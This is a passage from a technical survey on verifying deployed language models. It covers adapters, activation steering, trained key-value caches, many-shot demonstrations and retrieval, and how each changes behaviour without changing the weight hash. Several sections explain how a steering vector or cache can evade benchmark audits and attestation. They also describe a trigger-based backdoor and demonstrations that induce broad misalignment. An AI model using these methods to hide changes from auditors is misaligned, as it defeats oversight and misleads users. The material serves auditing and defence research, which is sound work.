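A norm limit gives some guarantee in principle. Shang and colleagues note that if the norm of Δ is at most ε, the model's output can move by at most *L*ε, where *L* is the most that the output can move per unit of weight change. They add that this bound can be conservative. In a network with many layers, *L* may be enormous, and a useful guarantee would then require an ε too small for any practical fine-tuning. Even a small movement can change which token the software picks. If the model scores a refusal at 5.0 and a harmful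 answer at 4.9, a shift of little more than 0.1 reverses their order.

The verifier could instead limit the number of bytes needed to describe the update. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on how far an adapter's average reward on new prompts can fall below its average on the training prompts, provided that both sets of prompts come from the same source. The bound is tighter for adapters with shorter descriptions. For a 26-byte adapter trained on 7,500 problems, it is about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, if the model answers each problem many times. The theorem holds for any reward within a fixed range, including one that favors harmful answers, so it does not show that an adapter with a short description is safe. If the adapter was trained on a harmful reward, the short description is evidence that it will misbehave about as reliably on new prompts as it did in training.

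Bounds on an update still have some use, since a tight limit on rank or sparsity makes it hard for an operator to pass off an unrelated model as a light revision of the tested one. The proof also keeps the weights private. But it covers only the weights behind the commitment, so the verifier needs separate evidence that the server runs those weights with no further adapter on top. A bias on the logits, as in the experiments by Dufour and colleagues, would not appear in Δ. Shang and colleagues say their method constrains "how parameters change, not how the model behaves", and recommend combining it with behavioral tests.

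Those tests have to run on the adapted model, and the auditor then needs to know that the same adapter is still in use. The operator could publish all 26 bytes of the adapter, along with the code that expands them. If the adapter is private, an attestation can include its hash alongside the hash of the base weights.

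## Golden Gate Claude: adding a vector to the model's activations

An operator can also change a model's answers without an adapter by altering the numbers the model computes while it runs, a technique called activation steering. In a well-known example, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3 Sonnet for 24 hours in May 2024 that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), if asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had neither added a system prompt nor fine-tuned the model.

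### Holding a feature at a fixed value

Inside a language model, every token has a vector called the hidden state, which each layer reads and adds to. Two days before the demo, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, described a way to break hidden states into recognizable parts. They trained a separate two-layer network, a sparse autoencoder, on hidden states from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. It approximates each hidden state as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a strength. They call each part a feature and its strength the feature's activation. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it.

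Let *x* be the hidden state and *d* the direction of the bridge feature, scaled to length 1. The feature's activation is

*a*(*x*) = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*)

where the vector *w* and the number *b* come from training the autoencoder. To steer the model, the researchers chose a target value *c* and held the activation there, which they call clamping:

1. The model runs as usual up to the middle layer and produces *x*.
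2. The autoencoder computes the activations of all features. The software sets aside whatever part of *x* their sum fails to reproduce.
3. The software replaces *a*(*x*) with *c*, leaves the other activations alone, and adds back the part it set aside.
4. The remaining layers continue from the result.

Only one term of the sum has changed, so the new hidden state is

*x*′ = *x* + (*c* − *a*(*x*))*d*

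The software repeats this at every token. Templeton and colleagues set *c* to 10 times the highest activation they had seen for the bridge feature, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. If that highest activation were 5, *c* would be 50. The software would add 50*d* on a token unrelated to the bridge, where the feature's activation is 0, and 45*d* on a token where it is already 5. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the value used in the public demo.

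These experiments typically used targets between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model usually broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

Clamping other features had effects that would matter more to an auditor. When the researchers clamped a feature for coding errors to a high value, the model reported an error in correct code, and at a strongly negative value it overlooked a real bug. They also used clamping to get around the model's safeguards.

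### A constant vector is a bias

Most steering methods are simpler and do without an autoencoder. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, give the usual formula, in which the software adds the same vector *v*, multiplied by a chosen strength α, whatever the input:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A common way to find *v* is contrastive activation addition. The researcher runs the model on many pairs of examples, each with one that shows the desired behavior and one that shows its opposite, and averages the differences between the paired hidden states.

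The bridge clamp is close to adding a constant vector. It sets the feature to 10 times its maximum activation. The activation normally lies between zero and that maximum, so the clamp adds between 9 and 10 times the maximum. A constant vector would differ from the clamp by at most a tenth.

A constant vector does the same thing as a bias, an ordinary kind of weight that a layer adds to its output regardless of the input. Suppose a layer receives *r* and adds *Wz* + *b* to it, where *z* is an intermediate result, *W* a weight matrix and *b* now stands for the bias. Steering the layer's output gives

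(*r* + *Wz* + *b*) + α*v* = *r* + *Wz* + (*b* + α*v*)

As with an adapter, the operator can therefore either have the serving code add α*v* to the activations or write *b* + α*v* into the weight file. Only the second changes the weight hash.

The 2-by-2 example used for adapters shows how a bias differs from a low-rank update. In that example, the base layer returned its input, and the adapter moved (1, 2) to (1, 3). Adding the constant vector (0, 1) to the layer's output gives the same result. For the input (2, 2), however, the adapter gives (2, 4) and the constant vector gives (2, 3), because only the adapter's contribution grows with the input.

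*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) states that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". This is true if the weights are only matrices, since a matrix multiplied by zero gives zero. Removing a direction *d* from the hidden state can be absorbed into a matrix, as *W*′ = *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*. *WAQS* (2026) covers a wider class of steering edits by computing both a new matrix and a new bias. If a model has no bias at the right place, the operator has to add one to the model file and use code that reads it.

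The position of a bias matters because one deeper inside the layer may pass through further operations before it reaches the hidden state. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) makes this point about biases that come before a nonlinear function. A bias also acts on every token, whereas serving code can apply a steering vector only to chosen tokens, such as those in the answer.

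Steering vectors are small. In Llama 3.1 8B, hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so a vector stored at two bytes per number takes up 8,192 bytes. Separate vectors for all 32 layers would take up 262,144 bytes in total. The model's weights take up about 16 GB at the same precision.

### Adapters that act as steering vectors

Some adapters learn to do little more than add one vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues found this in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), which studied models that work out a fact from indirect evidence in training data. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B on the distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, then tested whether it could name the city. Other tasks involved unnamed mathematical functions and a consistent preference for risky or safe choices.

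They used rank-64 LoRA adapters and found that an adapter on a single layer often matched or beat adapters on every layer. They then recorded the vector the single-layer adapter added at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They compared these 40 vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Almost all the similarities were close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter was adding different amounts of essentially one direction, even on text unrelated to its training.

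The published comparison omits the Risk Backdoor task, in which the model learns to make risky choices only when a trigger appears in the prompt. For the other tasks, Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors from scratch, and these matched or beat the adapters. *First-Order Steering* (2026) instead computes steering vectors from existing adapters by averaging out the adapters' dependence on the input.

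For the backdoor task, the researchers trained a vector that the software added at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. The model still made risky choices almost only when the trigger was present. The researchers suspect that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token takes information from, so that the trigger, if present, affects the answer. When they restored the original model's attention queries, which control this, the trigger stopped working. A verifier therefore cannot assume that a constant vector has the same effect on every input, and tests without the trigger could miss the change.

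Inspecting a vector sometimes gives a hint of what it does. For the safe-choice task, the tokens most closely aligned with the adapter's direction included "cautious" and "lowering". The vectors for cities and functions had no readable meaning.

### How reliably steering works, and what it damages

Steering is less reliable than the bridge demo might suggest. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that its success varies with the concept, the prompt's wording, the dataset and the layer, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) adds that it is highly sensitive to steering strength. The example pairs are part of the reason. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors work better when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions. Averaging differences that point in dissimilar directions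 gives a poor guide to the behavior.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured how much steering is possible before a model's other abilities suffer. Raj tested seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering each behavior up and down in each model gave 56 cases. For each case, Raj picked the steering strength that changed the behavior most while keeping losses on three standard benchmarks within a limit, then tested that setting on new questions. To pass, a setting had to keep both its effect on the behavior and its benchmark scores.

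| Permitted loss on each benchmark | Cases with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The behavioral effects carried over well, persisting in 23 of the 24 settings under the strictest limit. Most of the failures under that limit were on the benchmarks, and Raj cautions that some may be due to the strict statistical test rather than a real loss of ability. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on the target behaviors, so the vector's direction matters, not just the disturbance to the activations.

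An operator could use the same procedure to hide a steering vector by choosing one that leaves the auditor's benchmark scores nearly unchanged. Different tests might then reveal more than repeating those benchmarks would. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K math problems, which were not used to choose the settings, fell by 10.24 points on average. But Raj used only 64 of these problems, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

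In most of Raj's behavioral tests, the model chose between two answers, and the results did not always hold when it wrote freely. Another AI model graded these longer responses on a scale from 0 to 4. The sycophancy score changed as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with downward steering and 2.77 with upward steering. But steering toward refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51, and steering in either direction raised the hallucination score.

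Steering one behavior can also change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviors in three models and found widespread side effects. These were often lopsided, so steering toward one behavior may strengthen a second, while steering toward the second weakens the first. The paper also reports that many of these effects could be predicted, which would help an auditor who has the vector decide what to test. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can also cause the broad misbehavior that Rao and colleagues produced with a rank-1 adapter.

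### Which measurement would reveal the vector

A vector written into the weight file or the server's code changes the hash of whichever one holds it.

A vector in a separate file is easier to miss. The server program of llama.cpp, a popular open-source package for running models, accepts one at startup. Debian's *llama-server* manual lists options for naming the vector file, setting the vector's strength and limiting it to a range of layers. A measurement of the startup command covers the file's name but not the 4,096 numbers inside. The operator could replace the contents and restart the server with the same command, so the attestation has to include a hash of the file.

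Standard vLLM does not let operators alter hidden states in this way, but *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that does. A settings file specifies the default steering method, strength, layers and location of the vector, all of which an individual request can override. A hash of the file therefore identifies only the defaults.

*vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from a UK government code repository, allows a vector to be sent with a request. The plug-in sends the vector to the GPUs and applies it only to that request, even when the server is processing others in the same batch. Its developers have run it on models with up to a trillion parameters. Because the vector arrives with the request, neither a hash of the code nor a hash of the settings would reveal it. The code hash can show only that the server can accept a vector. An application company's server that forwards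 users' messages could attach a vector to each one, just as it could add a system prompt.

Response times are unlikely to reveal the vector. Xu and colleagues built their steering software on vLLM and measured its speed on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For long outputs in batches, steering one layer reduced throughput by 4%, from about 7,563 to 7,244 tokens per second. Ordinary changes in load could easily hide a slowdown of that size.

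To rule out steering, a verifier has to check installed plug-ins as well as the server's own code and startup command, because the *vLLM-lens* package registers itself with vLLM when installed, according to its PyPI page. The verifier also has to check adapters, since a server that rejects steering vectors but loads LoRA files at runtime could still receive an adapter that does nearly the same thing.

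## Prefix tuning and trained key-value caches

An operator can change a model's answers without changing its base weights or the written prompt by placing trained numbers in the key-value cache, which stores what the model has computed about earlier tokens. Adapters instead change the model's matrices, and steering vectors change its hidden states.

### Keys, values and the cache

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head multiplies each token's hidden state by three weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k*ⱼ of every token so far and averages the values *v*ⱼ, giving more weight to closer matches:

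*m*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

*t* = (*m*₁*v*₁ + … + *m*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (*m*₁ + … + *m*ₙ)

Here *t* is the head's output and *d* is the number of entries in a key. The attention a token receives is its share of the total *m*₁ + … + *m*ₙ.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. Serving software computes them once and stores them in the cache. Later tokens get information about earlier ones only through these stored vectors, and the model's matrices work equally well on vectors from another source.

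### Training a prefix

In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) introduced a way to train such vectors. They reserved a few positions before the input at every layer and trained only the keys and values there, to make the desired outputs more likely. Adjusting these directly was unstable, so they trained a smaller matrix and a network that expanded it into the prefix, then kept only the prefix.

In "Prefix-Tuning: Optimizing Continuous Prompts for Generation", a prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as GPT-2 did about as well as full fine-tuning at turning data tables into sentences. Prefixes did worse than full fine-tuning at summarizing news articles with another model, BART. Full fine-tuning scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, while a prefix scored 36.05 with 2% as many parameters as the model and 35.05 with 0.1%.

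Prefixes are larger than steering vectors but much smaller than the model. Take 100 positions in a model with 32 layers, where each position has 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per layer, as in Llama 3.1 8B. At two bytes per number, the size is

100 × 32 × (1,024 + 1,024) × 2 = 13,107,200 bytes

or about 13.1 MB. This is 50 times the size of a set of steering vectors for all 32 layers, and less than a thousandth of the size of the weights.

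A written prompt also fills the cache, but only with vectors that text can produce. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. LLaMA-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so text can produce at most 32,000 different key-value pairs at each position in that layer. A trained prefix can hold any numbers there, including ones that no text produces.

A soft prompt falls between a written prompt and a trained prefix. It replaces the tokens' initial vectors with trained ones and lets the model compute the keys and values as usual. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, point out that every written prompt has an equivalent soft prompt and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, but neither statement holds in reverse. They tried each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations.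 By adjusting a single soft-prompt vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations and had not exhausted the possibilities.

A verifier who has hashes of the weights and the written prompt can still miss a trained prefix, because adding one changes neither hash.

### What a prefix cannot do

The effect on a single attention head has a simple form. Let *t* be the head's output without the prefix, and let *p* be the average of the prefix's values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. With the prefix in place, the output is

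*t*′ = α*p* + (1 − α)*t*

The mixing weight α is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. It equals the sum of *m*ⱼ over the prefix positions divided by the sum over all positions.

Suppose two input tokens have *m* = 1 and *m* = 3, with scalar values 0 and 8. The original output is (1 × 0 + 3 × 8)/4 = 6. A one-position prefix with *m* = 4 and value 10 receives half of the attention, so α is 0.5 and the output becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Because α depends on the query, the same prefix can affect one token strongly and another hardly at all, whereas a steering vector usually has a fixed strength.

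In this example, the second input token still receives three times as much attention as the first after the prefix is added. Petrov and colleagues prove that, in general, a prefix reduces attention to all the input tokens by the same proportion, so it cannot change which of them a head attends to most. Fine-tuning can, because it alters the matrices that produce queries and keys. The restriction applies within one layer, but the prefix changes that layer's output, which can shift attention among the input tokens in the next layer.

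Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer model to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while a one-position prefix on the original model scored 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Another model learned four tasks without being told which one to perform, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. Adding a one-position prefix for a given task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model, a 12-position prefix combined two learned skills, sorting digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. A prefix of the same length scored 1% on a task that required counting repeated digits. In a four-layer model, a LoRA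 adapter with the same number of parameters as a 12-position prefix reached 92% accuracy on the counting task, while the prefix scored 0%.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) objects that prefixes can significantly change attention patterns in large language models, and more so as the prefix gets longer. This is compatible with the theorem, because a longer prefix can take a larger share of the attention, and the theorem does not require relative attention to stay the same in later layers.

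The restriction does little to reassure an auditor, because a harmful behavior may not require a new skill. Petrov and colleagues suggest that adversarial prompts succeed because safety training hides undesirable skills instead of removing them. If so, a prefix could elicit those skills too.

### Universal approximation

Months later, the same researchers published an apparently opposite result. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that one attention head with suitable frozen weights can approximate any continuous function on the surface of a sphere, given the right prefix. Each prefix position stores a point on the sphere in its key and the function's output at that point in its value. An input best matches the keys of nearby points, so the head returns roughly the outputs stored for those points. More positions and sharper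 attention make the approximation closer. With *T* + 2 layers, the construction extends to functions on sequences of *T* tokens.

The mixing formula shows why the two results are compatible. In the later construction, the frozen weights make the input tokens put almost no attention on themselves or one another, so α is almost 1 and *t* contributes almost nothing to the head's output. Relative attention among the input tokens is still unchanged, but it no longer affects the output. The output varies with the input through *p*, because different inputs attend to different prefix positions. Other frozen layers combine tokens when a task requires it.

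Real models probably do not have such weights. In the 2023 experiments, trained prefixes received attention in nearly the same proportions whatever the input, so *p* hardly varied. The later paper calls its sequence construction highly unlikely to arise from training on real data. The prefixes may also have to be impossibly long. The theorem's bound on prefix length grows as (1/ε)³⁷⁸ for the smallest sphere it covers, where ε is the permitted error, although a shorter prefix may be enough.

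Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a soft prompt can make a single attention layer approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, even if the layer's weights are random and untrained rather than specially designed. The prompt may have to be long or contain very large numbers. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* also proves universality for one-layer models, but shows that the number of soft-prompt vectors needed to memorize a dataset can grow exponentially with the size of the inputs.

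It is still an open question what a prefix of practical length can do in a given trained model. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss et al., 2025) argues that for some tasks no prompt is optimal, and that only changing the weights can achieve optimal performance. Auditors have no general rule for telling which behaviors a prefix cannot produce, so they have to test the model with the prefix loaded.

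### Caches that replace documents

Trained caches also have a commercial use. Companies often ask many questions about the same long document, and its ordinary cache takes up a lot of GPU memory. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains a much smaller cache to take the document's place.

The frozen model first writes questions and answers about short pieces of the document. It then processes each conversation twice, once with the relevant piece in the prompt and once with only the cache being trained. Training adjusts the cache to make the two sets of next-token probabilities as close as possible. On questions about patient records, caches that started as random numbers reached 29.9% accuracy, while caches that started as the keys and values of the document's first tokens reached 55.3%.

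Averaged over several benchmarks, the trained caches matched the quality of putting the whole document in the prompt, while using 38.6 times less memory and reaching 26.4 times the peak throughput. The memory savings depended on the material, reaching about 10 times for patient records and 100 times for research papers. The method also works on documents too long for the prompt. Eyuboglu and colleagues made a cache from a 484,000-token textbook for a model that accepts 128,000 tokens. Training a cache took about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs.

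In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained a separate cache for each document in large collections. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores out of 100 when the server loads only the right document or its cache.

| Questions about | No document | Full text | Cache 10 times smaller | Cache 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
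| Stories and articles | 43.6 | 82.5 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| Financial reports | 2.9 | 66.8 | 50.7 | 23.0 |
| Technical support notes | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.2 | 74.7 |

For financial reports, which are full of tables, the smallest caches lost most of the benefit of having the document. Knowing which document a cache came from is therefore not enough to predict the answers.

Caches can also interfere with one another. When Hardalov and colleagues trained caches for 20 patients separately, the model scored 73.6% with only the right cache loaded and 26.0% with all 20 loaded (chance is 20%). Training the caches together raised the score with all 20 loaded to 77.8%. Eyuboglu and colleagues had successfully combined separately trained caches for pairs of company filings, so the problem may depend on how many are loaded. A list of approved cache hashes would not show which caches the server uses together.

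A trained cache can affect answers to questions unrelated to its document. Eyuboglu and colleagues found little such effect, with accuracy on a general-knowledge test falling only from 54.7% to 54.3% as they enlarged a cache. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tested more broadly, with 1,500 knowledge and reasoning questions and 541 instruction-following prompts. Loading an irrelevant trained cache hurt performance more than putting the full irrelevant document in the prompt. Some answers attributed invented quotations to the document.

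Laguna and colleagues reduced the damage by adding general-purpose examples to the training data, and even 1% helped substantially. They also built a router that removes the cache when a request seems unrelated to the document. It correctly classified over 90% of both relevant and unrelated requests. With a router, the cache affects only some requests, so an auditor needs to know the routing rule as well as the cache.

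### Evidence that covers the cache

As with steering vectors, if the serving code can already load a trained cache, a hash of that code does not show whether one is in use. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that inference servers can load trained caches with minimal changes, using their existing mechanisms for reusing the cache of a repeated prompt.

One remedy is for the attestation to include a hash of what the cache contains before the model processes the declared prompt. If the operator uses no prefix, the measured code should ensure that the cache starts empty. The attestation also has to cover how the software numbers positions. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, but the proof depends on the user's tokens keeping the same positions in both cases.

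The hash would not reveal the cache's contents. Hardalov and colleagues warn that sensitive information in a trained cache may be hard to audit or redact, and that someone could use caches to serve disinformation or harmful instructions.

The other remedy is measured code that builds the cache only from declared text. The server starts with an empty cache, runs the attested weights on the text and rejects caches from elsewhere. The weights, text and code then determine the cache, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so a hash of the text can replace a hash of the cache. A server that saves caches to disk would have to authenticate them on reload, for example with a secret key that never leaves the protected environment.

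This second rule excludes Cartridges unless the measured code also does the training. Faster methods could make that easier. *Still* (2026) describes producing a compact cache in a single forward pass, without training one for each document. The attestation would then have to cover any additional trained weights the method uses.

A verifier who has both the weights and the cache can check whether the cache came from text. If it did, each first-layer key and value should match those of some token in the vocabulary, and the matching tokens reveal the text. The verifier can then run the model on that text and compare the deeper layers, allowing for rounding. A trained prefix would almost certainly fail this check.

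## Demonstrations and retrieved documents in the prompt

An operator can also change a model's answers, without changing the weight hash, by placing ordinary text ahead of the user's request. Demonstrations, which are examples of a task with their answers, can teach the model a task or make it give reckless advice on unrelated subjects. Documents that software retrieves from an outside store can lead the model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse.

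### From a few examples to thousands

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a bank wants to sort customers' messages by topic. It fills the prompt with old messages, each followed by its label, such as "lost or stolen card", then adds a new message without a label. The model continues the pattern and writes a label.

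Early prompts held few examples because models accepted little text. GPT-3's limit was 2,048 tokens, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), while later models such as GPT-4o accept up to 128,000. If each of the bank's examples takes up 27 tokens, GPT-3 has room for about 75 and the later models for more than 4,700. Researchers call prompting with hundreds or thousands of examples "many-shot learning."

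*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) measured how the number of examples in the prompt affects accuracy. On a set of bank messages with 77 possible labels, standard Llama 2, which accepts about 4,000 tokens, reached 56.4% accuracy with as many randomly chosen examples as would fit. A version adapted to accept 80,000 tokens reached 88.0%. Across five classification datasets, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the adapted model's accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points.

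The choice of examples matters less as the prompt includes more of them. For the bank messages, choosing examples similar to each new message instead of random ones added 51.5 points with one example in the prompt and 4.9 points with 1,500. An operator can therefore use one large fixed set for every request and compute its key-value cache only once.

The order of the examples also matters less when the prompt contains more of them. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many answers as shuffling 10. But grouping 1,169 examples by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points on a dataset with 151 labels. A verifier therefore needs a hash of the exact prompt text, because a list of approved examples does not specify their order.

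Adding examples does not help with every task. Zou, Khalifa and Wang found improvements in classification and summarization but no clear trend in translation and reasoning in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024). Some systems mix fixed and changing examples. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes caching a large fixed set and adding a few examples similar to each request. A hash of the fixed set covers only part of such a prompt, so the verifier also needs the pool of other examples and the rule for choosing among them.

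### Compared with fine-tuning

An operator could instead fine-tune the model on the same examples, which would produce new weights or an adapter, but putting them in the prompt sometimes works better. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash facts about invented celebrities, each stated with the name before the description. When they then asked for the name that matched a description, the model was almost always right if the facts were in the prompt and almost always wrong if it had been fine-tuned on them.

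The advantage was smaller in other tests. When the facts were part of a larger body of connected knowledge, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. In-context learning helped little when the data contained only one fact about a category. Fine-tuning also improved greatly when the researchers had a model infer further facts from the data and added them to the training set.

A prompt can have most of its effect with very few examples. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that prompting accuracy rose from 42.4% with one example to 89.3% with 16, but only to 89.6% with 32. Fine-tuning was still improving at 32. Bertsch and colleagues found that full fine-tuning gave the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than the prompt could hold.

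### Harmful answers as demonstrations or as documents

The examples in those studies were correct answers to harmless requests. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few pieces of bad advice in a prompt can cause emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that Rao and colleagues produced with a rank-1 adapter.

They drew ten separate sets of eight answers on each of two subjects, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, from public datasets. They presented each set in two ways. In the demonstration version, each harmful answer followed a user's question, and the prompt ended with a new question for the model to answer. In the document version, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts for the model to consult, without the users' questions.

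Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 questions on a wide range of subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as broadly misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

| Questions | Subject of the advice | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
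| All 64 | Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 |
| All 64 | Sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 |
| 35 unrelated | Finance | 28.6% | 1.1% | 27.4 |
| 35 unrelated | Sports | 31.4% | 1.4% | 30.0 |

The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding. None of the 35 unrelated questions involves money, physical risk, medicine, illegality or people in acute difficulty, so the model was not just repeating advice on the same subject. For example, when a user asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home.

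The gap was positive for all ten sets on both subjects, ranging from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 for sports. If the presentation made no difference, each set's gap would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all ten would have the same sign with probability 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

Human raters who did not know which prompt had produced each answer checked 320 answers. They judged 31.3% of the finance answers and 26.3% of the sports answers misaligned when the prompt contained demonstrations, compared with 0% and 1.3% when it contained documents. In a separate check of 80 answers, mostly from follow-up experiments, a human rater confirmed all 14 that Claude had marked as misaligned and found 20 more, so Claude's figures for those experiments are probably too low.

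The follow-up experiments show that the model needed both harmful content and a cue to imitate it. When the prompt presented one set of harmful financial advice as documents, adding an instruction to continue in the same manner raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 68%. When the prompt presented the advice as question-and-answer pairs labeled as negative examples, the model gave no misaligned answers. It also gave none when harmless documents were combined with the instruction to continue. A hash of the eight pieces of advice would be the same in all the harmful cases, so a verifier needs a hash of the finished prompt, including the labels and instructions around the advice.

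The type of message containing the advice can also matter. Liu and colleagues placed the advice in the model's own earlier turns or in the output of a software tool, and told the model to continue in the same way. Gemini gave misaligned answers at similar rates in both cases. With financial advice, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when the advice was in its own earlier turns and 1.0% when it came from a tool.

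An operator can also suppress the effect. Liu and colleagues tried two styles of attack on each subject, and between 40% and 56% of Gemini's answers were misaligned. After they added a system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in any of the four tests were misaligned. They did not test attackers who adapt to the system message, but the result means a hash of the demonstrations is of limited use without a hash of the system prompt.

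To test retrieval, the researchers built a collection of half harmful and half safe advice and used software to retrieve eight items for each question. About 26% of the retrieved finance items and 46% of the sports items were harmful. When the prompt presented the items as evidence, 1.0% of finance answers and 2.6% of sports answers were unsafe. When it presented the same items as behavior to continue, the figures rose to 18.8% and 54.5%. The effect on unrelated questions was less certain. For finance, 4.5% of coherent answers were misaligned, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For sports, the figure was 50%, but only 22 answers were coherent enough to count.

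GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap because they gave no misaligned answers in either condition, although the test was small, with 32 answers per condition. Open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap even with 128 demonstrations, and mostly refused or became incoherent. Kimi K2.5 showed a small gap with false beliefs and almost none with financial advice. More demonstrations do not always make the effect stronger. In one series with Gemini, 40.6% of answers were misaligned after two pieces of financial advice and 7.8% after 64 pieces, although that series used a single set of examples.

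An auditor therefore can't infer one model's sensitivity to demonstrations from another's. Closed models can change while keeping the same public name, so Liu and colleagues saved the outputs and access dates as a record of what they had tested.

### How retrieval builds a prompt

Many services put documents in the prompt automatically, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a model use recent or private information without retraining. The process has four steps:

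1. **Index.** Before any user arrives, software splits the documents into passages and stores them in a searchable form. A common method turns each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors.
2. **Query.** When a request arrives, the software turns it into a vector in the same way.
3. **Ranking.** The software finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the query and keeps the best few.
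4. **Insertion.** A template joins an instruction, the chosen passages and the user's request into one prompt for the model.

Suppose an index holds three passages with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and a request has the vector (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives similarities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.96. A service that inserts the two most similar passages into the prompt uses the third and the second. If the operator then adds a passage with the vector (0.6, 0.8), its similarity is 1, so it replaces the second passage in the prompt, even though the user's words, the model and the code have not changed.

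Large services rarely compare a query with every passage. They use approximate methods that examine a small part of the index. Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026) note in *Atlas* that two indexes of the same documents can then return different results. Evidence about the documents is therefore not enough to determine what the model receives.

### Retrieval and the safety of an unchanged model

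Adding reliable documents to the prompt can make a model less safe. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without retrieval. Their software searched more than 20 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia and inserted the five best matches. With retrieval, eight of the models gave many more unsafe answers. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

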